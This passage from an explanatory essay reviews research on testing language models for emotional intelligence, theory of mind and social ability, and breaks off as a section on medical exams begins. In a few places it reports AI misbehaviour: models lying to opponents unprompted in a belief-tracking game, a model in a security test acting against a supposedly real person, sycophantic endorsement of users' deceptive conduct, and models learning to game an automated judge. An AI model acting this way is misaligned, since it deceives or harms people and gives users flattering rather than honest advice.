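> (c) Say she can see how bad he feels, and ask if he wants to talk.
> (d) Suggest a checklist for the next bid.

With expert scoring, a panel of psychologists chooses the best answer. If they choose (c), it earns one mark and the others earn nothing. With consensus scoring, the designers give the item to a large sample of ordinary people, and each answer earns a mark equal to the fraction who chose it. If 55% choose (c) and 25% choose (b), then (c) earns 0.55 and (b) earns 0.25. Some tests instead use a theory to determine the right answers. Appraisal theory, for example, holds that each emotion follows from a way of judging events, so relief is the right answer when something unpleasant has just ended.

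All these keys can be wrong. An expert key can reflect a blind spot that the experts may share. Consensus scoring gives less credit to any answer that differs from the most popular one, even if it is better, so a test-taker who chooses (b) because people like Owen often hate being asked loses 0.3 of a mark despite reasoning sensibly. Consensus scoring also suits language models, because their training should make them good at guessing the popular answer. A key based on theory favours anyone who has read the theory, and the models' training data probably includes it.

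### What the models scored

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The figures for people come from the designers' original trials of the tests. The column for guessing shows the average score expected from random answers.

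| Test | What the test-taker does | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Chooses the most effective action for a person in a difficult situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Works out what a person feels, or what caused the feeling | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Chooses two thoughts in response to a setback at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
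| GECo Management | Chooses how to deal with an upset colleague or client | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| **Average** | | **27%** | **56%** | **81%** |

Guessing does well on GECo Regulation because two of the four thoughts are healthy ones, and each healthy choice earns half a mark. Of the six possible pairs, one contains both healthy thoughts, four contain one and one contains neither:

(1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 = 0.5

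People therefore scored only slightly better than chance on it. One reason may be that test-takers must say what they themselves would think. In one item, a boss complains that you neglected your other work while finishing a big project. Someone who honestly answers that they would decide the boss is always unfair loses marks. A model has no boss and no such habits to report, and Schlegel and colleagues say the models were instructed to choose the correct option. Part of the gap on the two GECo tests may therefore come from comparing what models know with what people do. This doesn't apply to STEM and STEU, which are about fictional characters and on which the models led by 26 and 18 points.

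The human baseline is also rather limited, since it comes from five groups of 112 to 200 people, most of them students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, two of them in short versions, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%. That cuts the models' lead from 25 points to 19, which is still a clear lead, and several of these models were small and cheap even by the standards of the time.

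The researchers also told ChatGPT-4 the answers to the questions it had missed, then asked it to write new tests in the same style, with new scenarios, options and answer keys. Other people judged 88% of the new scenarios not very similar to any original, so the model wasn't simply rewording the old ones. The 467 adults then each took both versions of one test. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT-4's versions, and the paper reports that the two were equally difficult.

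That average combines two large differences in opposite directions. On STEM, people scored 69% on the original and 93% on the new version, presumably because the new version's wrong answers were too obviously wrong. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on the new version. ChatGPT-4's version of STEU was close to useless as a test. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones, was 0.11, and psychologists often want at least 0.7. But the original STEU reached only 0.41, and just one of the five original tests passed 0.7, so these tests are noisy even when used on people.

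All five tests are in writing, so they leave out facial expressions, tone of voice and pauses. Schlegel and colleagues did not use the part of GECo that tests recognising emotion from nonverbal cues. They cite a 2018 article for the claim that software already matched people at recognising emotion from video and audio. That claim deserves some caution because the creators of such specialised systems usually test them on benchmarks closely related to what they built them to do, as *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* points out. The five tests also give all the relevant facts in a few sentences, so they don't measure whether a model can remember what a person said days earlier in a long conversation and notice when they contradict it.

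### Whether the same score means the same thing

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test made for people can produce a number for a machine without measuring the same thing. For example, a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may read zero, but that doesn't mean the robot has died. Tests made for people are also checked only on people. Designers try their questions on a sample of people, keep the ones whose answers correlate with each other, and check that the scores relate to something else about those people.

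Their main technical idea is measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. Psychologists often describe the score on one question with a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here *X* is the score on the question, ξ is the test-taker's level of the ability, and α reflects how easy the question is. The loading, λ, is how strongly the ability affects the answer, and ε is everything else, such as luck. A test is invariant if two test-takers with the same ξ have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose two pupils are equally good at mathematics, but only one knows the rules of baseball. A word problem about baseball is harder for the other pupil, so comparing their scores is unfair. With a machine, the loading could differ as well. If a model has memorised the answer to a question, its λ for that question is zero, and a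 correct answer is no evidence of the ability.

Sühr and colleagues checked a personality questionnaire this way. One of its statements, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60, which means that open-mindedness accounted for 36% (0.60 squared) of the differences in their answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the share about 6%. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave each one the same answer every time.

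This example is weaker than it looks because the human figure comes from differences among 470 people, while the other comes from repeated runs of one model. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times wouldn't show the usual pattern either, since their answers would vary with mood and boredom, not personality. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a model as a population is disputable, and that there is no agreement on whether a model should count as an individual, a population or something else. The emotional-intelligence results have the same problem, because the significance tests in that paper count sixty runs of six models as sixty test-takers.

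A fairer check would look at the pattern of mistakes across many models. Schlegel and colleagues took a first step and found that, on 105 questions, models tended to do better on the ones people found easier, with a correlation of 0.46. They suggest that people and models may use the same cues in the text. That is possible, but the correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation among questions unexplained, and the models agreed with one another much more closely than they did with people.

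A more familiar worry is that the models were trained on the test material. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how developers could game human intelligence tests by studying the tasks and writing the solutions into a program. Language models can gain a similar advantage by accident if their training data includes the test questions. The questions for STEM and STEU are available online, while those in GECo Regulation are protected by copyright. Adjusted for guessing, the models' scores were between 71% and 73% on all three tests. The similar scores are only weak evidence against memorisation, because copyrighted text can still end up in training data. But a model that had memorised the answer keys should have scored close to 100%, so memorisation is probably not the main explanation. A model might still have learned the psychology behind the keys from textbooks, and whether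 that counts as cheating or as knowing about emotions is partly a matter of taste.

The most serious difficulty is that a model's test score may not show how it will behave. In people, test scores have some connection with behaviour. Schlegel and colleagues cite evidence that people who know more about emotions come across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. A person who can tell on a test that someone needs company brings the same temperament and wish to be liked to real encounters. A model may pick the kind option when asked but fail to offer it forty messages into a conversation, especially if its developer has trained it to keep replies short. People, too, often do worse in daily life than they can on a test. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that AI will reliably perform at its best in every interaction because it doesn't get tired, but their experiments didn't test this.

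The link between test scores and behavior has sometimes failed for language models. They can pass the bar exam, but they can also invent court cases, which few people who pass it do. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. They also cite 2026 work by Jung and colleagues, in which models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality didn't carry over to related tasks.

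### The chatbots that failed a dementia test

Low scores can mislead as well. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to look for early dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 is normal. ChatGPT-4o scored 26, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The researchers diagnosed mild cognitive impairment in most of the chatbots and noted that "older" ones did worse, as older patients do.

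In a person, 16 points would be alarming. Dementia damages many abilities at once, so someone who can't draw a clock may well have trouble managing money or medicines too. The chatbots did well on naming, attention and language, and lost many of their points on drawing and connecting things on a page, where they sometimes made pictures out of typed characters. When asked where they were, most replied that it depended on where the user was. The neurologists recognised this kind of answer from patients with dementia, but it is fairly sensible for a chatbot. The "older" models were ones that had been released earlier, and nobody had tested the same model twice to see whether it got worse.

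In one of the extra tests, patients describe a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy is about to fall while stealing biscuits. All the models described parts of the scene correctly, but none expressed concern for the boy, which Dayan and colleagues called an absence of empathy often seen in one form of dementia. One of these models, ChatGPT-4, also averaged 79% on the emotional-intelligence tests, well above people. Neither result shows how it treats someone in distress, though the drawing result hints at a difference between knowing the kind response and volunteering it.

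The paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, where doctors traditionally publish real research with a joke in it. Language Log's *Age against the machine* pointed out that quite a few news outlets had apparently missed the joke. In Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*, a Boston researcher objected that the test suits human faculties and has little to do with the text work chatbots might do in a hospital. Roy Dayan replied that critics had taken the framing too literally, and that the team wanted to show how human cognition differs from the way these models process information.

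The low marks on the doctor's test did reflect a real weakness with pictures and space, though the diagnosis of dementia made no sense. In September 2026, *Humans Outperform Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) in Non-Verbal Tests* reported that people were still better than models at mentally rotating shapes and reasoning with figures. This year's AI Index also reports that the best models have trouble reading clock faces.

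### Checking the scores against conduct

Psychologists can't observe emotional intelligence directly, even in people, so they trust a test partly because its scores predict other things, such as how colleagues rate someone after an argument. Researchers could likewise check whether models with higher scores handle upset people better. If they do, the score is useful for choosing a model, whether or not it reflects the same inner ability as in people.

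Sühr and colleagues would accept much of this. They want tests that make risky predictions, and they point out that researchers can experiment on models in ways they can't on people, such as changing a model's training and testing it again from a fresh start. But they think a new test must do more than agree with other AI tests. Larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests may agree only because both reflect size.

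Suppose researchers give 30 models an emotional-intelligence test and a mathematics test, then have strangers rate how each model deals with angry customers. Both tests correlate with the ratings at 0.6, and with each other at 0.9. The correlation between the emotional test and the ratings, once mathematics is held constant, is:

(0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.17

The test adds very little to the mathematics score as a guide to conduct, although it looked like a decent guide on its own. If the figure had stayed near 0.6, the researchers would have had a much better reason to say they were measuring something emotional.

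Such a study also needs models whose scores differ. The six that Schlegel and colleagues tested averaged between 76% and 84%, which leaves little room for the better ones to stand out. Companies also replace their models every few months. A test that predicted the behaviour of last year's models may not work for this year's, so someone would have to keep checking. Psychologists have to revise old tests too, but people change much more slowly.

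### When the model has to write the reply

Several groups of psychologists have had models write to people about their troubles instead of answering multiple-choice questions. For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from a version of GPT-4 and from people. The human writers were the best five of ten online workers in two experiments and volunteers from a Toronto crisis line in the other two. Across the four experiments, 556 people rated the replies for compassion from 1 to 5.

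| Experiment | Raters | Human writers | Did raters know who wrote what? | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected online workers | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 197 | Selected online workers | Half of them | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis-line volunteers | Half of them | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

Psychologists express such differences as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap divided by how much the scores vary. In the first experiment, *d* was 0.73. Because each rater judged both kinds of reply, this means roughly three in four raters gave the AI the higher average. Telling raters who wrote the replies reduced the gap. In the third experiment, the AI led by 0.83 points among raters who didn't know and by 0.38 among those who did.

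These results are consistent, but the comparison favors the machine in some ways. Crisis volunteers learn to talk on the telephone, and here they had to write a paragraph to an imaginary person. Third parties rated the responses, rather than people in trouble. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found that the trained volunteers did no better than the selected amateurs, so the method probably misses much of what crisis workers know, such as how to find out whether a caller is in danger.

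The choice of human writers matters as well. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a painful situation and chose, each time, whether a person or an AI would reply. The replies were truthfully labelled as human or AI. In the second study, undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, and participants rated the AI's replies about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the third study, selected writers and crisis volunteers wrote the human replies, and the AI's lead fell to about 0.2. The third study also used different situations, half of them happy, so the better writers may not explain the whole change.

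*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, found eight studies that measured empathy. AI replies were generally as empathetic as doctors' or more so, with one study finding no significant difference. In the best-known study, clinicians rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to questions on a public internet forum as empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors' answers. The doctors were answering strangers and may not have had time for much more than the facts.

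### Understanding, feeling and being cared for

These ratings tend to blend several things called "empathy." Cognitive empathy is understanding another person's emotion, and affective empathy is feeling something in response to it. Whether that person feels cared for is a separate question with its own evidence.

The evidence is strongest for cognitive empathy. Models choose the right emotion in written stories more often than most people do, and they write replies that show understanding. This suggests a great deal of knowledge about how emotions work, at least in the Western settings the tests come from. It is much less certain whether that understanding holds up when the facts come out slowly and in the wrong order.

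None of these experiments measures affective empathy, because a score can't show whether a machine feels anything. At most, they show whether its replies sound as if it does. In March 2026, *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* examined chatbots' answers to questions relevant to young melanoma survivors. All the chatbots scored higher for understanding and trust than for emotional responsiveness, with ChatGPT averaging 6.36 and 5.35 respectively.

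Whether people feel cared for depends partly on who they think is writing. In the nine studies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people described emotional situations of their own and read a reply. AI wrote every reply, but participants who believed a person had written theirs found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The label alone had a modest effect on empathy ratings. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports a *d* of 0.34 for empathy in the original study and 0.47 in a repeat with 272 people. With a *d* of 0.34, a randomly chosen participant who credited a human would give a higher rating than one who credited AI about 60% of the time.

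In Zhao's results, the label lowered people's ratings of how far the author shared their feelings and cared about them, but made no significant difference to how well they thought the author had understood them. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that replies emphasising shared emotion and care accounted for most of the effect. People will apparently credit a machine with understanding them, but want sympathy to come from a person.

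Participants in the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues also tended to choose the human over the AI, doing so 57% to 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some of Rubin's participants would rather wait days or weeks for a person than get an immediate answer from a chatbot.

A test of the machine alone can't measure how cared for people feel, because identical words comfort them more or less depending on what they believe about the author. Those attitudes may fade as people get used to chatbots, but *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend on them alone. A parent's empathy is still valuable when the child fails to recognise it, and therapy could help people who avoid it because they distrust psychologists. If that is right, asking people how cared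 for they felt may undervalue a chatbot that does them good and overvalue one that only makes them feel better for an evening. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to tell the difference.

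## How is social ability measured, and what do the tests show?

Someone can know exactly how an upset colleague feels and still make things worse. Social ability also includes keeping track of what people know, guessing what they will do next and changing course when they react badly. Most AI tests of social ability are still sets of questions. *ZenGen* (2026) evaluates models on five social benchmarks, and four of them consist entirely of multiple-choice questions, 19,412 in all. Some newer tests put the model in a social situation and score what it does.

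### Where will Maxi look?

The standard question about other minds comes from developmental psychology. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 to find out when children understand that someone else can be wrong. It runs roughly like this:

> Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate. Where will he look?

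The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi didn't see his mother move the chocolate to the green one. A child who says "green" has reported where the chocolate is, not where Maxi thinks it is. The move is essential because if the chocolate had stayed in the blue cupboard, a child who never thought about Maxi's mind would have given the right answer too. Most children begin to pass at around four.

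In a 2024 study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested models on forty new tasks of this kind, which an assistant wrote by hand so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). A model got credit for a task only if it also correctly answered control versions in which the character was right about the facts, so it couldn't succeed by always naming the object's old location.

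Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had shown in 2023 that small changes to a test could make an earlier model fail. In one classic item, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if she couldn't. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go. *Understanding Large Language Models* offers the more charitable explanation that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. If that explains the mistake, it came from a poor grasp of transparency rather than an inability to reason about beliefs.

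Models have improved a great deal since then, but the weakness remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the format can still make them fail.

Many of the older questions have also become too easy. *AwarenessBench* (2026) takes items from an existing theory-of-mind benchmark and drops every item that three baseline models all answer correctly. This keeps the test useful for comparing models, but it also lowers scores, so the results can't show how a model handles ordinary social questions.

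Some researchers have looked inside models to see how they get their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a simple classifier could read both what the character believed and what was true from the internal activity of two small models. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced the answers of two open models to components that detect when a representation no longer matches the world. Their comparisons included out-of-date photographs, which misrepresent the present without involving anyone's beliefs. The models seem to treat Maxi's belief somewhat like an old photograph, although Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have machinery specifically for beliefs. A general mechanism would be good enough for most purposes if it worked reliably, but it might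 not help much with someone who is only pretending not to know.

### Acting on what someone else knows

Babies and animals can't explain their answers, so psychologists who study them observe their behavior and use controls to rule out other explanations. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* criticizes AI researchers for not generally adopting such methods. Ackerman (2026), however, drew on them in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, turning the false-belief test into a game.

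The model plays on a team with a character called B, against C and D. It reads a description of people moving objects between containers and going in and out of a room. The game then names one character who will have to say what is in a particular container, such as the bag. Before that character answers, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask a question. A correct answer earns that character's team a point.

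If B left before C swapped the ball in the bag for a banana, B is about to give a wrong answer. Telling B about the swap loses half a point but gains a whole one. If B saw the swap, telling B only loses half a point. The model therefore has to work out what B believes, without being asked to describe the belief.

Ackerman gave the game to 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without first writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest models matched people at tracking what the other characters knew, but even these failed when they had left the room themselves and needed to ask what had changed. When allowed to reason in writing, the best models were nearly perfect at every part of the game.

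Models that answered immediately scored lower when the story included more changes of belief, but their scores changed little when it included more events that left everyone's beliefs the same. This is some evidence that the models were tracking beliefs and not just responding to the story's length or wording. The human baseline comes from only ten people, drawn from chat groups about AI alignment, and Ackerman used it only to check that the game was playable.

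Models did much worse on a picture-based test. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed nine models a table with coloured blocks and a "director" on the far side. A partition hides one block from the director. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says "move the largest block", he must mean the largest one he can see.

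Asked which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71.3% of the time. Asked which block to move, they were right 12.0% of the time. That average describes none of them. There were twelve scenes, and Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve right, Claude Opus 4.7 got one and the other seven models got none:

(12 + 1 + 7 × 0) ÷ (9 × 12) = 13 ÷ 108 = 12.0%

When the researchers asked about the director's view before asking about moving, in the same prompt, the average score for moving rose to 59.3%. Several models went from zero to ten or more, though GPT-5.4 stayed at zero. So most of the models could take the director's view but only did so when something drew their attention to it. The main test also ruled out step-by-step reasoning, which improved several models' results when it was allowed. People make this mistake too. In published studies, adults score about 44 percentage points lower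 on acting on the director's view than on saying what the director sees, while the gap for the models is 59 points.

### A conversation with a private goal

*SOTOPIA* (2023), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests social ability through role play. The software sets a scene and gives each of two characters a profile and a private goal. In an example from *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), Sam wants to persuade Mia, who has already said no once, to come on a trip. Language models usually play both characters, though a person can play one. The players talk and can also describe gestures and actions.

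Afterwards a judge scores each character on seven dimensions. The judge is typically a strong language model, according to *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025). *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reports that a character earns 0 to 10 points for achieving the goal and loses up to 10 for breaking social rules. The overall score is the plain average of all seven dimensions. If Sam lies to Mia about who else is going, he might gain three points for getting her to come and lose three for dishonesty, which would leave his overall score the same as if he had told the truth and achieved less.

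*SOTOPIA* compared GPT-4's marks with people's and found that the two agreed best on whether a character had reached its goal, with weaker agreement on some of the other dimensions. *SOTOPIA-π* then used GPT-4's marks to train a small model, and found that GPT-4 rated the trained model higher than human judges did. Any model trained on an automated judge's marks can learn to produce whatever the judge marks highly, including things that people wouldn't like.

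In other tests, nobody knows how closely the AI judge's marks match people's. Zhang and colleagues also asked models to describe short animations in which two triangles seem to coax or mock each other. Three AI judges gave the models an average of 2.31 out of 5 for recognising intentions, against a published figure of 4.3 for adults. The judges' marks were within half a point of human marks on 14 sample answers, but nobody checked them against human marks on the models' actual answers. The models saw sixteen still frames, while the adults had watched a film.

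A language model playing Mia may also be much easier to win over than a real person who doesn't want to go on the trip, because developers train models to be agreeable.

### Opponents and allies

Games can be scored by their rules, without a judge. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games. One was the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer's choice. Models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that adapted to them. Some models also played under a second prompt, with instructions to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

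| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 earned about as much as people did. The researchers credit the second prompt with better reasoning about the opponent. That explanation fits GPT-4.1 but not Gemini, whose payoff rose by more than half even though it predicted the employer less accurately than a coin flip would have. A good payoff is only indirect evidence that a player has understood its opponent, because groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more. The prompt may therefore have helped some models just by making them less repetitive.

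The rock-paper-scissors test used three opponents. The first did not model the player, the second predicted the player's choice, and the third also took into account that the player might be predicting its choice. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and scored higher than the 184 human players did on average. But the people had three seconds per choice and GPT-5 had no time limit, so the result partly compares quick decisions with slower ones.

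*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition with 944 AI agents from 76 teams. One game was a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players talk and then privately decide whether to cooperate with or betray the others. Another was Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words it refers to. In Secret Mafia, two groups with hidden roles try to vote each other out.

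The partners and opponents were all AI agents, and many of them broke the rules by mistake. In Secret Mafia this happened so often that an agent could climb the rankings by staying in the game while others made illegal moves, so its rank might show little about whether it could lie or spot a liar. The prisoner's dilemma gave cleaner results. Google DeepMind's public Game Arena has since added poker and Werewolf, a game similar to Secret Mafia, to test social dynamics and risk, as *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced in February.

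In an older experiment, from 2022, Meta's program Cicero played against people in an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. Over 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. This shows that a machine could negotiate with strangers well enough to outscore most of them, at least in a board game. But Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program, so its success doesn't show that a language model could have done the same alone.

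### Rules that nobody explains

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn unwritten rules by watching. A new worker at a care home, for example, has to learn which chair belongs to whom and who may change the television channel.

The model controls a newcomer in a small simulated place such as a café, with six to ten characters in all. It has errands to do, like ordering and leaving. The place also has a hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving only by certain doors. There are 50 such rules, deliberately arbitrary so that knowing about real cafés doesn't help. When any character breaks the rule, everyone sees a red X appear on it. After 200 steps the model is tested in new situations, and it succeeds only if it finishes its errands without breaking the rule.

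Claude Opus 5 did best. It completed 95.7% of its errands, but it both completed the errand and followed the unstated rule only 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did both 44.0% of the time, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. So the models could mostly follow the rules but had trouble working out what they were.

The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Seeing others punished helped less, and seeing others behave correctly hardly helped. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from characters of another group. It saw other characters break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the rule only after it got a red X itself. People said they had relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

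The human score of 88% reflects the best performance on each rule, not the average, so it shows that the task is possible but not how well a typical newcomer would do. Newer models have come out since.

| Test | Who plays the others | What decides the score | How well an AI judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA* | Usually another language model | Usually a language model | Best on reaching the goal, weaker on some other dimensions |
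| Inspection game, rock-paper-scissors | An algorithm | Rules of the game | No judge |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | People | Rules of the game | No judge |
| *MINDGAMES* | Other AI agents | Rules of the game | No judge |
| *NormGym* | Scripted characters | A program that checks the rule | Median rating of 4 out of 5, for a side analysis of what models believed the rule was |

In March 2026, alongside their list of ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a contest for outsiders to write new tests. It covered the five abilities where they saw the largest gaps, including social cognition. Entrants had a month. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and four grand prizes of $25,000.

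*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, explains the thinking behind a winning entry on executive functions, such as planning and flexibility. It argues that a test should infer an ability from a model's decisions instead of asking the model about itself, and should use games so simple that a model can fail only because it lacks that ability. Both ideas would suit social tests. The post acknowledges that the further a game is from the real task, the weaker the reason to think that a good score will carry over, and zxsimon doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

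### Measuring the effect on people

Researchers can test a model's persuasiveness without role play by measuring whether it changes people's minds. The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had talked to a model that tried to persuade them with those of a control group.

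A conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and the most persuasive set-up moved them 15.9 points. These are large effects for one short conversation about politics. The test measures the shift in people's views, so it doesn't need a judge to decide whether the model was convincing.

The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with facts and claims. Tailoring the argument to the particular person added very little, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiment hardly tested the social ability a human canvasser uses when watching a voter's face and dropping an argument that isn't working. It also compared the models' effect with hearing no such argument, not with talking to a human persuader, so the 9.4 points don't show whether the models persuade as well as humans do.

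### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of these tests make it clear that there is a social problem to solve. In ordinary use nobody points the problem out, so a model's propensities matter as well as its capabilities, as Burnell and colleagues note. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting in words what someone thinks) and functional theory of mind (behaving accordingly).

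A model can act against its own stated judgment. In the game by zxsimon, a small Claude model had spent days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake", then that it had to finish what it had started, and went on building. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a security test by the institute with higher stakes, in which a model acted against a target it had been told was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that doing so would be harmful.

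Sometimes a test of ability accidentally reveals a tendency. In Ackerman's game, a model can give up half a point to lie to an opponent so that the opponent answers wrongly. The models that reasoned in writing did this without any suggestion that they should, and some did it well. The lies counted as correct moves, and they show that a model can use its understanding of someone's beliefs against them.

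The best-studied bad habit is sycophancy, agreeing with users to please them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. If people approved of the user's conduct in 40 cases out of 100, for example, the models would approve in about 60.

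We can't tell from this alone whether the models were flattering people or were simply more lenient. A related paper from 2025, *ELEPHANT*, gave models both sides of the same moral conflict, one at a time. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong. Leniency might explain some of this, but a model with a settled view of who was to blame would have given the two sides different answers.

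Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. So users, whose ratings gave chatbots such high marks for empathy, can also rate a model more highly for giving bad advice about other people. Training a model on those ratings will probably make it give more of that advice.

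### The parts that researchers have barely tested

Researchers can now measure several social abilities reasonably well: tracking what others believe, outguessing an opponent, learning a simple rule from other people's reactions, and changing someone's mind in one conversation. The newest models appear to track others' beliefs at close to human level when they have time to reason. There is much less evidence about relationships that last more than a few hours or involve more than two people.

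*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tests social ability by putting characters through a series of episodes in which later conversations depend on earlier ones. With a simple form of memory, models got worse at reaching their goals as the history grew, while people did consistently well. The reason for the decline is unclear. A model that offends a friend in the tenth episode may have handled an old quarrel badly or lost track of it, and better memory would fix only the memory problem.

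In existing group tests, the other members are scripts or other models. The characters in *NormGym* show disapproval immediately and publicly, with a red X. In a real staff room, a sign of disapproval might be a slightly shorter answer than usual from someone who was already in a bad mood. Real groups also have factions, so a newcomer who pleases one may annoy another.

Trust appears in the prisoner's dilemma only as a decision to cooperate when betrayal would earn more points. Players who trust wrongly lose some points, but in real life they could lose a friend or their savings, or have to keep working with the person who betrayed them.

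Hardly any tests measure repair after a conflict. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people wanted to make up with somebody else after asking a model for advice, not whether the model itself could make amends to a person it had let down, for instance by admitting that it gave bad advice and helping to deal with the consequences. Researchers could ask people to rate the model's apology, but a sycophantic model would probably write a very good one. A better measure would be whether the person was right to rely on the model again some months later. That would require real users and a long follow-up, and researchers would have to either wait for a model to fail someone or arrange a failure.

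## Does a high medical score show clinical skill?

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have given AI systems an exam and then watched people try to use them. Clinical skill is the ability to assess and help a particular patient. It requires asking the patient questions, making judgements under uncertainty, communicating clearly and building a working relationship with the patient, so a written exam tests only part of it.

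### The licensing exam

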